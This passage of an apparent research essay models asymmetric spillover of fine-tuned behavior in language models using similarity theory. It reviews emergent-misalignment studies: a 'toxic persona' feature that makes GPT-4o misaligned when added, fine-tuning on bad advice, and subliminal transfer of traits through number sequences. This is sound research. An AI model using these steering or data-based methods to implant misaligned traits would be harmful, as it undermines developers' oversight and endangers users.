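Tversky describes an experiment with block letters that is closer to the case where one prompt adds to another. In it, 32 people saw two letters flash up one after the other and said whether they were the same. One letter, the standard, stayed the same for a block of trials and served as the referent. Some letters contain others, as E contains F. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the other letter, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard. This fits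 the model with α > β, which predicts greater similarity when the richer letter is the referent.

Language models show little sign of the country effect. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (Uprety, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the 21 pairs on eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, with three wordings and four temperatures (settings for how random the answers are). Nine of the 96 combinations met both of the study's criteria, which were significantly higher scores when the less prominent country came first and no significant difference when one prompt asked for both orders together.

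Nine of 96 tests is not many, because about five would find the first effect by chance at the 5% level. GPT-4 did show the effect with the wording closest to the original study, but only at one temperature. The models tested are also old now. The experiment measures what a model writes when asked to rate two countries, which may have little to do with how fine-tuning changes the model.

### Opposite forecasts from the same features

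Suppose the default assistant has three features: it is helpful, polite and clear. A pirate mentor has the same three and two more, pirate speech and a love of the sea. Let f count features and set θ = 1. With weights in Tversky's direction, say α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the scores are

- default to pirate: 3 − 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 0 = 1.4
- pirate to default: 3 − 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.6

so a behavior trained in the pirate should spread to the default more readily than the reverse.

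A Bayesian account of generalization by Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths leads to the opposite forecast. It builds on Shepard's reasoning about generalization. Each feature stands for a hypothesis about how far the trained behavior extends. Perhaps the behavior belongs in all polite contexts, or perhaps only in those with pirate speech. After seeing the behavior in x, the learner keeps the hypotheses that include x. The probability that the behavior also belongs in y is the share of the remaining weight on hypotheses that include y as well:

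P(y | x) = f(Y∩X) / [ f(Y∩X) + f(X−Y) ].

Features that only the target has do not appear, because a behavior seen only in x gives no reason to consider them. The formula is a special case of Tversky's ratio model, a second way of combining the same sets that keeps similarity between 0 and 1:

S(y, x) = f(Y∩X) / [ f(Y∩X) + α f(Y−X) + β f(X−Y) ].

The Bayesian account sets α = 0 and β = 1, which gives a probability of 3/3 = 1 from default to pirate and 3/5 = 0.6 from pirate to default. With the same weights, the contrast model gives scores of 3 and 1.

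The account also gives a reason why some features should weigh more than others. If the examples are a random sample of the contexts where the behavior belongs, a hypothesis that covers fewer contexts makes each example more likely. After n examples, its weight is proportional to 1/|h|ⁿ, where |h| is the number of contexts it covers. Suppose each shared feature covers ten contexts and each pirate feature covers two. The probability that the behavior belongs in the default is 0.3/(0.3 + 1), or 0.23, after one pirate example and 0.06 after two. Fine-tuning often uses thousands of examples, which on this reasoning should leave almost no spillover from a distinctive prompt. But goblins became more common outside Nerdy, so either models are not ideal learners of this kind or they don't treat every training example as new evidence.

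Gentner (2002), in *Exhuming similarity*, objected that these weights (α = 0 and β = 1) reverse Tversky's. People find Nepal more similar to China than China to Nepal, and Tversky explains this by giving China's many distinctive features a low weight when China is the referent. The reversed weights give those features full weight, which wrongly predicts that people find China more similar to Nepal than Nepal to China.

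This seems right as a criticism of a theory of judged similarity, to the extent that judgments follow the formula. But Tversky's reason for α > β is that a person comparing two things pays more attention to one of them, and nobody makes such a comparison during fine-tuning. The Bayesian account describes the step from an observed case to a new one, which is much closer to spillover. Its weights are therefore better justified for fine-tuning than Tversky's, although this doesn't show that a model generalizes as the account describes.

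The forecast also depends on which context has more features. The pirate seems richer because its prompt asks for more. But the default assistant may have features that never appear in its prompt, such as a habit of refusing dangerous requests, and a role-play may switch some of them off. If the default has five features and the pirate has only three of those five, the scores swap:

| Richer context | Weights | Default to pirate | Pirate to default |
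|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate | α = 0.8, β = 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Pirate | α = 0, β = 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Default | α = 0.8, β = 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Default | α = 0, β = 1 | 1 | 3 |

If behavior spreads more easily from the default to the pirate, that fits both the Bayesian weights with a rich pirate and Tversky's direction with a rich default. The opposite finding would fit the other two rows. So feature-based similarity predicts a direction only if researchers fix both the weights and the list of features before looking at the grid.

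### Persona vectors

Researchers can look for the features in the model's hidden states instead of inventing them. A persona vector is a direction in hidden-state space that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. Researchers usually compute it by averaging the hidden states of answers that show the trait and subtracting the average for answers that don't.

The vector can then be used to measure the trait or to change it, and *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes both uses in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. To measure a trait, the researchers take the inner product of the vector with the hidden state at layer 20, averaged over the answer. To change behavior, they add a multiple of the vector to that layer while the model writes, which is called steering. Measuring prompts this way could supply the sets X and Y, if a context counts as having a trait when its inner product is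 above some threshold.

Counting traits makes most sense if they are separate, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that the directions for some personality traits overlap, such as agreeableness and openness. When the researchers made all the directions perpendicular, steering became much less effective, apparently because the traits depend on some shared structure. They instead separated only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites earlier work that successfully combined traits by adding nearly perpendicular vectors, but also a study in which the directions for the Big Five traits depended on one another.

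Traits that look separate in hidden-state space may not affect behavior independently. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* compares three sets of traits in three families of models. Traits from two personality frameworks, the Big Five and Myers–Briggs, gave nearly independent vectors, with an effective rank of 97–99%, where 100% would mean full independence. An ad hoc collection of traits reached only 85%. Yet removing all the overlap between the vectors hardly changed the model's behavior. The angle between two trait vectors is therefore a poor guide to whether strengthening one trait will affect the other, and a count of shared and distinctive traits may have the same problem.

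### Persona features

Sparse autoencoders come closer to Tversky's sets of features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection. Each direction is a feature, and the network learns these features in training, so nobody has to name them in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, then used 44 test prompts to see which features had become more active. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

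The strongest of the ten features, called the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Many of the others relate to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. The change in this feature alone also separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one.

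Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas from its original training text, including bad ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a persona likely to give such advice, which makes that persona's other behaviors more likely too. In the contrast model's terms, bad car advice and a plan to rob a bank are similar because they share a feature, even though their subjects differ.

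The features also give some indication of which behaviors will appear. Training on obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm, and those models gave more satirical or absurd answers. Subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement instead. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. These links are only suggestive, and the comparison on satire used one training run per dataset.

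The toxic persona feature can also predict misalignment before a behavioral test detects it. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test detected misalignment only when bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But measuring the activation requires fine-tuning a model on each dataset, so researchers can't use it to choose a source context before any training.

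In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. They compared models fine-tuned on harmful medical, legal or security advice with models fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that features of the field would cancel out. From the features that changed most, they picked about 30 per model whose descriptions sounded relevant, such as jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), mockery and manipulation. About a fifth of these produced misalignment when used for steering. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B led to misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

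Features picked at random from the same group had almost no effect. In three of the models, their best misalignment rates averaged 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features picked by meaning. The size of a feature's change was not correlated with its effect under steering. This is a problem for using activation as f, because the most active features in a context aren't necessarily the ones responsible for behavior.

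Sharing a feature with the training data is not enough for a behavior to spread either. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the misaligned features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did, so the format of the text or its machine-written phrasing must also matter.

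Some features protect against misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features that make a misaligned model more aligned when strengthened but can do little to make an aligned model misaligned. Several of them relate to answering or giving advice. Vetter and colleagues likewise found that harmful fine-tuning weakened features for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant. This supports the idea that the default persona is rich and has features that other personas lack. The contrast model's single weight for all of one context's distinctive features is therefore probably too crude, since it would count a missing safeguard the same as a missing verbal habit.

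### A subspace shared by four domains

The steering results show that a feature can produce a behavior. Showing that spillover depends on shared features requires removing them during training and checking whether the behavior still spreads. Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf did this for Qwen2.5-14B in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

Nadaf extracted the features before any harmful fine-tuning. The model answered a question under a neutral system prompt. It then processed the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in hidden states came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf collected many such differences in each of four domains and kept the four main directions per domain, out of 5,120 dimensions.

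The persona directions for the four domains overlapped substantially. On a scale from 0 for subspaces at right angles to 1 for subspaces that coincide, the average overlap between domains was 0.513, compared with 0.00078 expected for random subspaces. Most of what the shared persona directions captured was something other than writing style or topic, since their overlap was only 0.182 with the shared style directions and 0.097 with the shared topic directions. Style had been a possible explanation because style directions overlapped even more between domains, at 0.801.

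During fine-tuning on bad advice, Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the hidden states at every step by subtracting the part of each state that lay in it. This cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model raised misalignment to 45.4% at the highest strength that kept answers coherent, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect. The random subspace is a weaker control than it looks, because it probably carried much less of the hidden state's activity than the persona subspace did.

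Nadaf found that removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was writing its answers, was much less effective, reducing misalignment by 36%. So the subspace seems necessary for the disposition to form, but the model may be able to express the disposition in other ways once it has formed.

Nadaf removed the same subspace from the gradient, so that training could not change the weights along it. This had almost no effect on misalignment, which was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the removal. This run trained fewer of the model's weight matrices than the hidden-state experiment did, so the two are not exactly comparable. Still, the result suggests that the features through which a behavior spreads can differ from the directions in which training changes the weights.

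Nadaf also tried to forecast the spread from the first training step. The forecast uses a margin M, the log-probability of a misaligned answer to an unrelated question minus that of an aligned answer. If u is the first step that the optimizer would take, the predicted change is

R = ∇M · u,

the inner product of the margin's gradient with that step. On 75 groups of questions, the correlation between R and the actual change in the margin was between 0.77 and 0.80, and it held up to 375 steps later.

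That is a strong forecast for something computed before training, but it mostly shows which questions are easy to move. Nadaf found that a first step on harmless chat pointed slightly more toward misalignment than a first step on insecure code, with cosines of 0.0233 and 0.0192. When the code was identical, a framing that implied bad intent gave a higher R than an educational framing in 69% of the groups. But in the answers the fine-tuned models wrote, the order was if anything reversed, with 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version. The first step therefore helps rank targets for one source but is much less useful for ranking sources.

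The overlap of two subspaces is the same in both directions, so it corresponds to the shared part of the contrast model and can't explain why behavior spreads more from one domain to another than the reverse. Training on bad financial advice raised the margin on medical questions by 51 nats, but training on bad medical advice raised it on financial questions by only 11. This comparison covers just one pair of domains.

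Another result fits the Bayesian account well. Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over all four domains raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 nats, while merging four separately trained models raised it by about 116. A Bayesian learner would drop every hypothesis that didn't cover all four domains, leaving only broad ones. The difference is small, and the rates of misaligned answers did not clearly confirm it.

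These results come from one model of one size, fine-tuned with one method. Nadaf started from a model that already had its assistant training, so it is unclear whether the subspace comes from the original training text or from later training. The biggest problem is that removing the subspace also removed the trained behavior. The score for giving bad advice in the training domain fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Part of that fall is automatic, because the score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, but the intervention may also have removed the model's ability to play any bad character. Because the rates inside and outside the training domain are both close to zero, narrowness is close to zero too, and the intervention doesn't help a developer who wants a behavior to stay in its source context.

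Concept ablation during fine-tuning, a method by Casademunt and colleagues, also removes chosen directions from the hidden states, but finds them by comparing the original model with a fine-tuned one. Nadaf reports that it reduced misalignment about tenfold, but required completing a misaligned fine-tune first. Gentler methods have done worse. A penalty on trait directions failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions, and steering a 7B model away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. If a trait can move from one direction to another during training, a list of features made beforehand may miss the one that ends up carrying the behavior.

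### Learning the weights from data

The dispute over α and β would matter less if a model could learn them. Gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, but an item is either in a set or not. *Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) avoids this problem by representing each feature as a vector. An item has a feature if its inner product with that vector is positive, and the size of the product is the feature's contribution to f. Training can then adjust the feature vectors along with θ, α and β.

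In the cosine example, the nerdy mentor is at (4, 3) and the legal adviser is at (0, 5), where the coordinates are playfulness and formality scores. The features here are playfulness (1, 0), formality (0, 1) and being more playful than formal (1, −1). The mentor has all three, with sizes 4, 3 and 1. The adviser has only formality, with size 5. If a shared feature counts at the smaller of its two sizes, the shared part is 3. The mentor's distinctive part is 4 + 1 = 5, and the adviser's is 0. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the score is 3 − 0.8 × 5 = −1 from adviser to mentor and 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 2 from mentor to adviser. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.60 in both directions.

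Doumbouya and colleagues put layers of this kind, which compare their input with learned prototypes, into standard networks. On a bird-recognition task with the rest of the network frozen, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 44.9%, though the new layer also had more parameters. When the whole pretrained network was trained, accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 83.7%. A version of GPT-2 trained from scratch predicted text better with about a third fewer parameters, but one variant that started from existing weights did slightly worse than the ordinary model.

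In the trained networks α was larger than β, so an input's distinctive features had more weight than the prototype's. The layers learned to classify birds and predict words, and a different task might well produce different weights, so this result is not clear support for Tversky's direction over the Bayesian one.

The same layer could learn to predict the rates in a training–evaluation grid from the hidden states of a target context and a source context. The sign of α − β would then be estimated rather than assumed. Neither Doumbouya and colleagues nor the studies of persona features by Wang, Vetter and Nadaf fitted the contrast model to such a grid. Fitting it would require a large grid, because three contexts give only six off-diagonal cells, while even the toy example above has nine adjustable parameters (six in the features and three in the weights) and real hidden states have thousands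 of dimensions.

### What counts as a feature

*On the similarity of features* (1988) raises a more basic objection to describing similarity by features. It argues that people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can define them in advance or apart from a context. For example, the pirate and the default assistant are both polite only if a pirate's politeness is similar enough to the assistant's to count as the same feature. If it isn't, they share two features, the default has one of its own, and the pirate has three. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the scores fall from 1.4 and 2.6 to −0.6 and 0.6. The predicted direction stays the same because each context still has as many features as before, but the predicted amount of spillover changes a lot.

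Tversky partly accepted this point, noting that any test of the model also tests the researcher's choice of features. Sparse autoencoders don't remove the problem. Their features become active when the hidden state has a large enough inner product with a learned direction, and Tversky networks also use inner products. In practice, feature models of neural networks therefore use the same geometry as cosine similarity, but add a threshold for each feature and separate weights for each item's distinctive features.

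A list of features can also miss how the parts of a situation are related. Gentner asked 19 people whether a blacksmith repairing a horseshoe was more like a blacksmith having lunch or an electrician repairing a heater, and 15 chose the electrician. Relations matter in emergent misalignment too, where the effect of fine-tuning on insecure code depends on whether the user asked for insecure code. A list containing only "code" and "security flaw" would be the same in both cases.

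## When transfer is stronger in one direction

People's ratings of how similar two countries are change by less than half a point, on average, when the order of the countries is reversed. Transfer between training tasks can be far more lopsided. Training on one task can even improve performance on a second task when training on the second worsens performance on the first. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, measured transfer in both directions for every pair of eight kinds of training task.

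### A map of transfer between tasks

Siboni and Rostami used the language model GPT-5-mini to turn passages from 110 research papers on motor control into exercises. Four of the eight kinds of exercise require a written answer: definitions, causal explanations, critiques of a study's methods, and multi-hop questions, which combine two pieces of evidence. The other four are filling in a blank, matching terms, multiple choice with one correct option, and multiple choice with several. Because all the exercises come from the same papers, they differ much more in what they ask than in subject matter.

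Each fine-tuning run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among the kinds of task in its mixture. The researchers then tested the model on a kind of task that the mixture had left out. For each tested task T, they fitted

accuracy(T) = μ(T) + sum over sources S of β(S→T) · z(S),

where z(S) is 1 if the mixture includes S and 0 if it doesn't. They then subtracted the average of the seven β values for that target. A value of +5 therefore means that accuracy on T is five points higher when S takes the place of an average source. The 56 values, one for each ordered pair, make up the transfer map. The whole study took 751 runs, on five sizes of Qwen3 and on Mistral-24B.

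If transfer were symmetric, the map would have a correlation of 1 with its transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped). The correlation was 0.30 for Qwen3-32B and 0.29 for Mistral-24B. At 0.30, the best possible symmetric score could account for only about 65% of the squared variation in the map, compared with 50% if the two directions were unrelated.

Random error in the estimates also lowers this correlation, so Siboni and Rostami tested each pair separately. The 95% interval for the difference between the two directions excluded zero in 14 of 28 pairs on Qwen3-32B and in 13 on Mistral-24B, where chance alone would produce one or two. In three pairs on Qwen3-32B and four on Mistral-24B, one direction was clearly positive and the other clearly negative. On Qwen3-32B, for example, definitions raised multi-hop accuracy by 5.3 points relative to an average source, while adding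 multi-hop questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points outright. (Relative to an average source, they lowered it by 1.2.)

On both models, transfer was most uneven between multi-hop questions and causal explanations. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on multi-hop questions raised its accuracy on causal explanations by 10.7 points, but fine-tuning it on causal explanations raised its accuracy on multi-hop questions by only 2.6. Fine-tuning on critiques hurt multi-hop questions the most, lowering accuracy by 9.7 points.

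The map was similar across models. For the three reasoning targets (causal explanations, multi-hop questions and critiques), the Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B maps had a correlation of 0.88, and the smaller Qwen3 models agreed with the largest at 0.76 to 0.92. Siboni and Rostami conclude that transfer is a property of the data. However, the evidence covers only two model families, and the models' maps agreed less well on a second, much smaller set of texts about cancer immunotherapy. If they are right, a developer could measure the directions on a small model and use them for a large one.

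The researchers also tested whether the map could predict accuracy. For each target, they used the map to choose a mixture and recorded the gain they expected over training on all seven other tasks before training the models. Across eight comparisons, their predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, while a prediction of no change was off by 6.2. The map did not work as a guide to training order. Siboni and Rostami expected higher accuracy when the more helpful of two tasks came last, but this held for only one of the five pairs of sources in their main test.

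### Choosing sources by similarity

Siboni and Rostami compared the map with a simpler method of choosing training data, which keeps the sources whose text embeddings are closest to the target's. With multi-hop questions or critiques as the target, mixtures chosen from the map did better on both models, by 3.1 to 9.7 points when both methods kept the same number of sources. With causal explanations as the target, the two methods differed by at most 1.5 points. Each comparison used only one training run per mixture, so the small differences are weak evidence.

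Embedding similarity did worst with harmful sources. When it was used to select five sources for multi-hop questions, the selection included critiques, and its deficit grew to 12.9 points on Qwen3-32B and 15.9 on Mistral-24B. Training on critiques can hurt performance on multi-hop questions even when the two look very similar.

However, this comparison doesn't test whether transfer is symmetric. Choosing sources for one target uses only one direction of each pair, so a symmetric score could in principle rank the sources for any one target correctly. Embedding similarity did badly because it predicted poorly which sources help. The evidence against symmetry comes from pairs in which transfer is stronger in one direction than the other.

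All these results concern the transfer of skills, not personas. Accuracy on a new kind of question can rise because the model has learned facts, a way of reasoning or an answer format, and only some of these have an equivalent when a verbal habit spreads. Format probably did affect the scores. A written answer counted as correct if its embedding was close enough to that of a reference answer. In two of the eight comparisons that had a recorded forecast, the measured effect disappeared or reversed when Siboni and Rostami looked only at single-sentence answers. Narrower mixtures also contained more examples from each source, so the measured effect of a source partly reflects how many examples it contributed.

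### Preference probes across seven personas

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found an asymmetry between personas, though they compared hidden states and did not measure spillover. They had Gemma-3-27B choose repeatedly between two tasks and gave each task a utility score, which was higher the more readily the model chose it. They did this for the default assistant and for six personas set by a prompt, including a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian and an evil character.

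For each persona, they trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, to predict that persona's utilities. They then applied each probe to the hidden states of every other persona and correlated its predictions with that persona's utilities. These correlations averaged about 0.44. In all 42 ordered pairs, the probe trained on one persona predicted the other's utilities better than the first persona's actual utilities did, so the personas partly share a way of representing preferences.

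The correlation often depended on which persona supplied the probe. Across the 21 pairs of personas, the median gap between the two directions was 0.19, and the largest, between the evil character and the mathematician, was 0.45. Overall, the contrarian's probe transferred best and the slacker's worst, even though the slacker's was the best at predicting its own persona's preferences and the contrarian's was the worst. The evil character's preferences were the hardest to predict with other personas' probes. The cosine between two probes is the same in both directions, so it can't explain these gaps. It was also low, averaging 0.09.

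It is unclear how far this applies to fine-tuning. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, probes hardly transferred between that persona and the default assistant, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. Probes did transfer to character-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, so fine-tuning doesn't always prevent transfer.

### Senders and receivers

Sending and receiving are easier to separate in subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. The source and target here are two models instead of two contexts. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned small models to prefer an animal, such as dogs, and had them write sequences of numbers. They then trained other models on these numbers and measured how much more likely those models were to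 name the animal than models trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

Swapping teacher and student often changed the amount of transfer considerably, even between models of the same size and design. One model, trained from scratch with the same nominal settings as Pythia-160M, passed its preference strongly to two others but received little from either. Pythia-160M showed the opposite pattern, with strong transfer from the two models it was paired with and little transfer to them.

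But Pythia-160M can also be the stronger source. When Tang and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token, Pythia-160M passed a preference for bears to every larger Pythia model they tested, up to 2.8 billion parameters, and took little from any of them. The relative strength of the two directions also varied with the animal, and for one pair of models the stronger direction reversed partway through training. A source effect measured in one experiment may therefore not hold in another.

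Models can acquire the two abilities at different times. Tang and colleagues saved copies of one model at several stages of its original training and used them as teachers and students. In the experiments with next-token probabilities, copies from step 2,000 could pass a preference to much later copies, but those later copies could pass almost nothing back.

For the experiments with numbers, the researchers filled in 13 grids, each with 13 stages as teachers and the same 13 as students. They fitted the transfer from teacher stage t to student stage s as a product,

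M(t, s) ≈ a(t) · b(s),

where a(t) is how well a stage teaches and b(s) is how readily it learns. This explained 79% to 96% of the variation in cells held out from the fit, compared with 52% to 76% for a formula that added the two effects. A correction for stages that are close together raised the range to 90–97%. However, a symmetric rule that looked only at which of the two stages was earlier also explained 64% to 90%, so most of what these grids contain is not about direction.

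### Source effects and target effects

If some contexts send more and others take more, a difference between two directions doesn't show that similarity itself has a direction. The psychologist Eric Holman put this into a formula in 1979, and Robert Nosofsky later used it to argue that many asymmetries reflect what he called stimulus bias, a property of the individual items. As Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, states it, the proximity of item i to item j is

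p(i→j) = F[ s(i, j) + r(i) + c(j) ].

Here, s is an ordinary symmetric similarity, r and c each depend on a single item, and F is any increasing function. For spillover, r(i) is the source effect of context i and c(j) is the target effect of context j. Cosine similarity could serve as s, and two extra numbers per context, r and c, would account for the direction.

Tversky's contrast model is a case of this formula if the prominence measure f is additive. The target's distinctive features then have the measure f(Y−X) = f(Y) − f(X∩Y), and the source's have f(X−Y) = f(X) − f(X∩Y). Putting these into the contrast model gives

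S(y, x) = (θ + α + β) f(X∩Y) − β f(X) − α f(Y).

The first term is the same in both directions, the second depends only on the source, and the third depends only on the target. Tversky's asymmetry therefore depends only on the difference between the two items' total prominence, not on anything specific to their pairing.

The Bayesian account also separates into a symmetric similarity and an effect of the source context. Its probability that a behavior seen in x also belongs in y simplifies to f(X∩Y)/f(X). On a log scale, the numerator gives the symmetric similarity and the denominator gives the source effect. The two accounts can disagree about whether transfer is stronger from the default assistant to the pirate mentor or the reverse, but both imply that the asymmetry comes from properties of each context taken separately.

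Johannesson tested a version that gives each item one number, its prominence, on seven datasets. In one of them, six people rated the similarity of nine countries in both orders. A symmetric model had an average relative error of 0.154, and adding a prominence for each country reduced it to 0.043. That is a large reduction for eight extra free parameters. If the differences between the two orders were pure noise, those parameters would account for only about a fifth of the squared differences. The model was less impressive at predicting missing ratings, since it needed at least about 57 of the 72 ratings to match the symmetric model's lowest error.

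An item effect could have several causes. Tversky attributed it to prominence, while Carol Krumhansl attributed it to density, proposing that an item seems less similar to others when many items surround it. *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis* (Corter, 1987) tested Krumhansl's proposal by adding items close to a chosen one, such as nearly identical ellipses. Density had no detectable effect in three experiments with similarity ratings or in two where people judged whether items were the same or different. It did have an effect when people had to identify single letters, which Corter attributes to how they choose among possible answers. In fine-tuning, larger gradients could cause a source effect, and a target effect could arise when a context already shows the behavior almost as much as it can.

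### The triangle test

Two contexts can't show whether direction belongs to items or to pairs, because a source effect and a target effect can reproduce any difference between two rates. Three contexts can. Suppose first that F does nothing, so that the effects simply add up. The similarity cancels when one direction is subtracted from the other:

p(i→j) − p(j→i) = g(i) − g(j), where g(i) = r(i) − c(i).

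The number g is a context's net tendency to send. Adding these differences around a triangle of contexts A, B and C gives

[g(A) − g(B)] + [g(B) − g(C)] + [g(C) − g(A)] = 0.

If the measured differences clearly don't sum to zero, source and target effects can't fully explain the asymmetry, and some of it depends on the particular pair of contexts.

In the invented grid from the beginning, the rates were 30% from the nerdy mentor to the helpful assistant and 60% back, 50% from the assistant to the legal adviser and 40% back, and 10% both ways between the adviser and the mentor. The differences around the triangle are

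(30 − 60) + (50 − 40) + (10 − 10) = −20.

The grid fails the test by 20 points. If the rate from the adviser to the assistant were 20% instead of 40%, the sum would be −30 + 30 + 0 = 0, and a g 30 points higher for the assistant than for the other two would explain every difference.

Measured rates have sampling error. With 100 answers per cell, the sum in this grid would have a 95% margin of error of about 21 points, so a researcher couldn't distinguish −20 from zero. With 400 answers per cell, the margin would be about 10 points. Variation between training runs would widen both margins.

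The choice of F matters too. Suppose three models have teaching strengths of 1, 2 and 3 and learning strengths of 3, 1 and 2, and transfer is the product of the teacher's teaching strength and the learner's learning strength, as in the formula that Tang and colleagues fitted. Transfer is then 1 from the first model to the second and 6 back, 4 from the second to the third and 3 back, and 9 from the third to the first and 2 back. The differences are −5, 1 and 7, which add up to 3 rather than 0, even though the asymmetry comes entirely from properties of the individual models. Multiplicative effects therefore require taking logarithms before subtracting, or equivalently comparing the products around the triangle in each direction, which are both 36 here.

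No choice of F fits the invented grid. The rates between the mentor and the adviser are equal, so the two have the same g. The distance from 30% to 60% must therefore equal the distance from 40% to 50% on whatever scale the effects add up. No increasing function can make those distances equal, because the second range lies inside the first. A grid like this would count against both the contrast model with additive f and the Bayesian account.

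### Triangles in the transfer map

Siboni and Rostami did not run this test, but they published Qwen3-32B results in both directions for all 28 pairs, which is enough to apply it. They subtracted each target's average, but this does not affect the test because the average depends only on the target and so cancels around any triangle.

For causal explanations, multi-hop questions and definitions, the three differences are −8.16, −6.51 and +4.73 points, which add up to −9.94. The first two differences imply that definitions should help causal explanations 14.67 points more than causal explanations help definitions, but the measured difference is 4.73 points.

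The table below gives the sums for all four triangles among the written-answer tasks. The first interval combines the published 95% intervals as if their errors were independent. The second assumes the worst case, that all three errors shift the sum in the same direction.

| Order around the triangle | Sum | Independent errors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal explanation, multi-hop, definition | −9.9 | −13.5 to −6.3 | −16.1 to −3.7 |
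| Causal explanation, multi-hop, critique | −7.8 | −11.5 to −4.1 | −14.3 to −1.5 |
| Causal explanation, definition, critique | −8.6 | −11.6 to −5.5 | −13.8 to −3.5 |
| Multi-hop, definition, critique | −10.8 | −13.6 to −7.9 | −15.4 to −5.9 |

None of these intervals includes zero. The four sums aren't independent, because any three determine the fourth. Of the 56 triangles the eight tasks form, 21 have intervals that exclude zero even in the worst case, and each of those contains at least two written-answer tasks. The sums for the 28 triangles with at most one written-answer task are all compatible with zero, so in those triangles a source effect and a target effect are enough to explain the difference between directions.

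Three asymmetries in transfer form a cycle. Definitions help causal explanations more than the reverse, causal explanations help multiple choice with several correct options more than the reverse, and that kind of multiple choice helps definitions more than the reverse. The intervals for all three differences exclude zero. The signs of the differences depend on the choice to measure effects against an average source, but their sum around the cycle, 9.0 points, does not.

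A less interesting explanation would be that some targets move more than others. Sources changed accuracy by −2.3 to +1.2 points on definitions and by −9.7 to +5.3 points on multi-hop questions. Dividing each target's effects by their typical size (the root mean square) corrects for this difference. The four sums in the table then become −1.5, −3.2, −3.9 and −2.2, each with a margin of about 1.0 if the errors are independent. The failure remains, although only the sums for the two triangles that contain both causal explanations and critiques would still exclude zero in the worst case. Switching from accuracy to log odds would make little difference to the first triangle, because average accuracy on its three tasks was between 21% and 36% for every size of mixture.

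So for these skills, part of the asymmetry in transfer seems to depend on the specific pair. The published intervals may be somewhat too narrow because they come from resampling the mixtures, not from repeating each run with new random seeds, but the sums are large compared with them. No symmetric similarity measure can fully predict this map, even with a source effect and a target effect added for every task.

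Personas could be different. The contrarian's probe was the stronger source in several pairs, and the evil character was generally a hard target. Source and target effects would produce this pattern, but so would asymmetries specific to some pairs. A triangle test on spillover needs measurements in both directions between every pair of at least three personas, with enough answers per measurement to detect a sum of 10 or 20 points.

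## Typical category members in human and model inference

If fine-tuned behavior spreads more strongly from some contexts than from others, typicality may explain why. In psychological studies of how people extend new facts, people told that robins have an unfamiliar property are more willing to believe that other birds have it too than are people told the same thing about penguins, which are less typical birds.

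### Prototypes and typicality

Eleanor Rosch showed in the 1970s that people consider some members of a category better examples than others. On the traditional view, all birds are equally good examples because they all meet the conditions for being a bird. For *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), Rosch had 209 students rate 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one. She explained in the instructions that a retriever is a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese less so. People agree closely on such ratings, even for categories whose boundaries they dispute. They rate robins and canaries as better examples of birds than penguins and emus, and chairs and sofas as better examples of furniture than clocks and vases.

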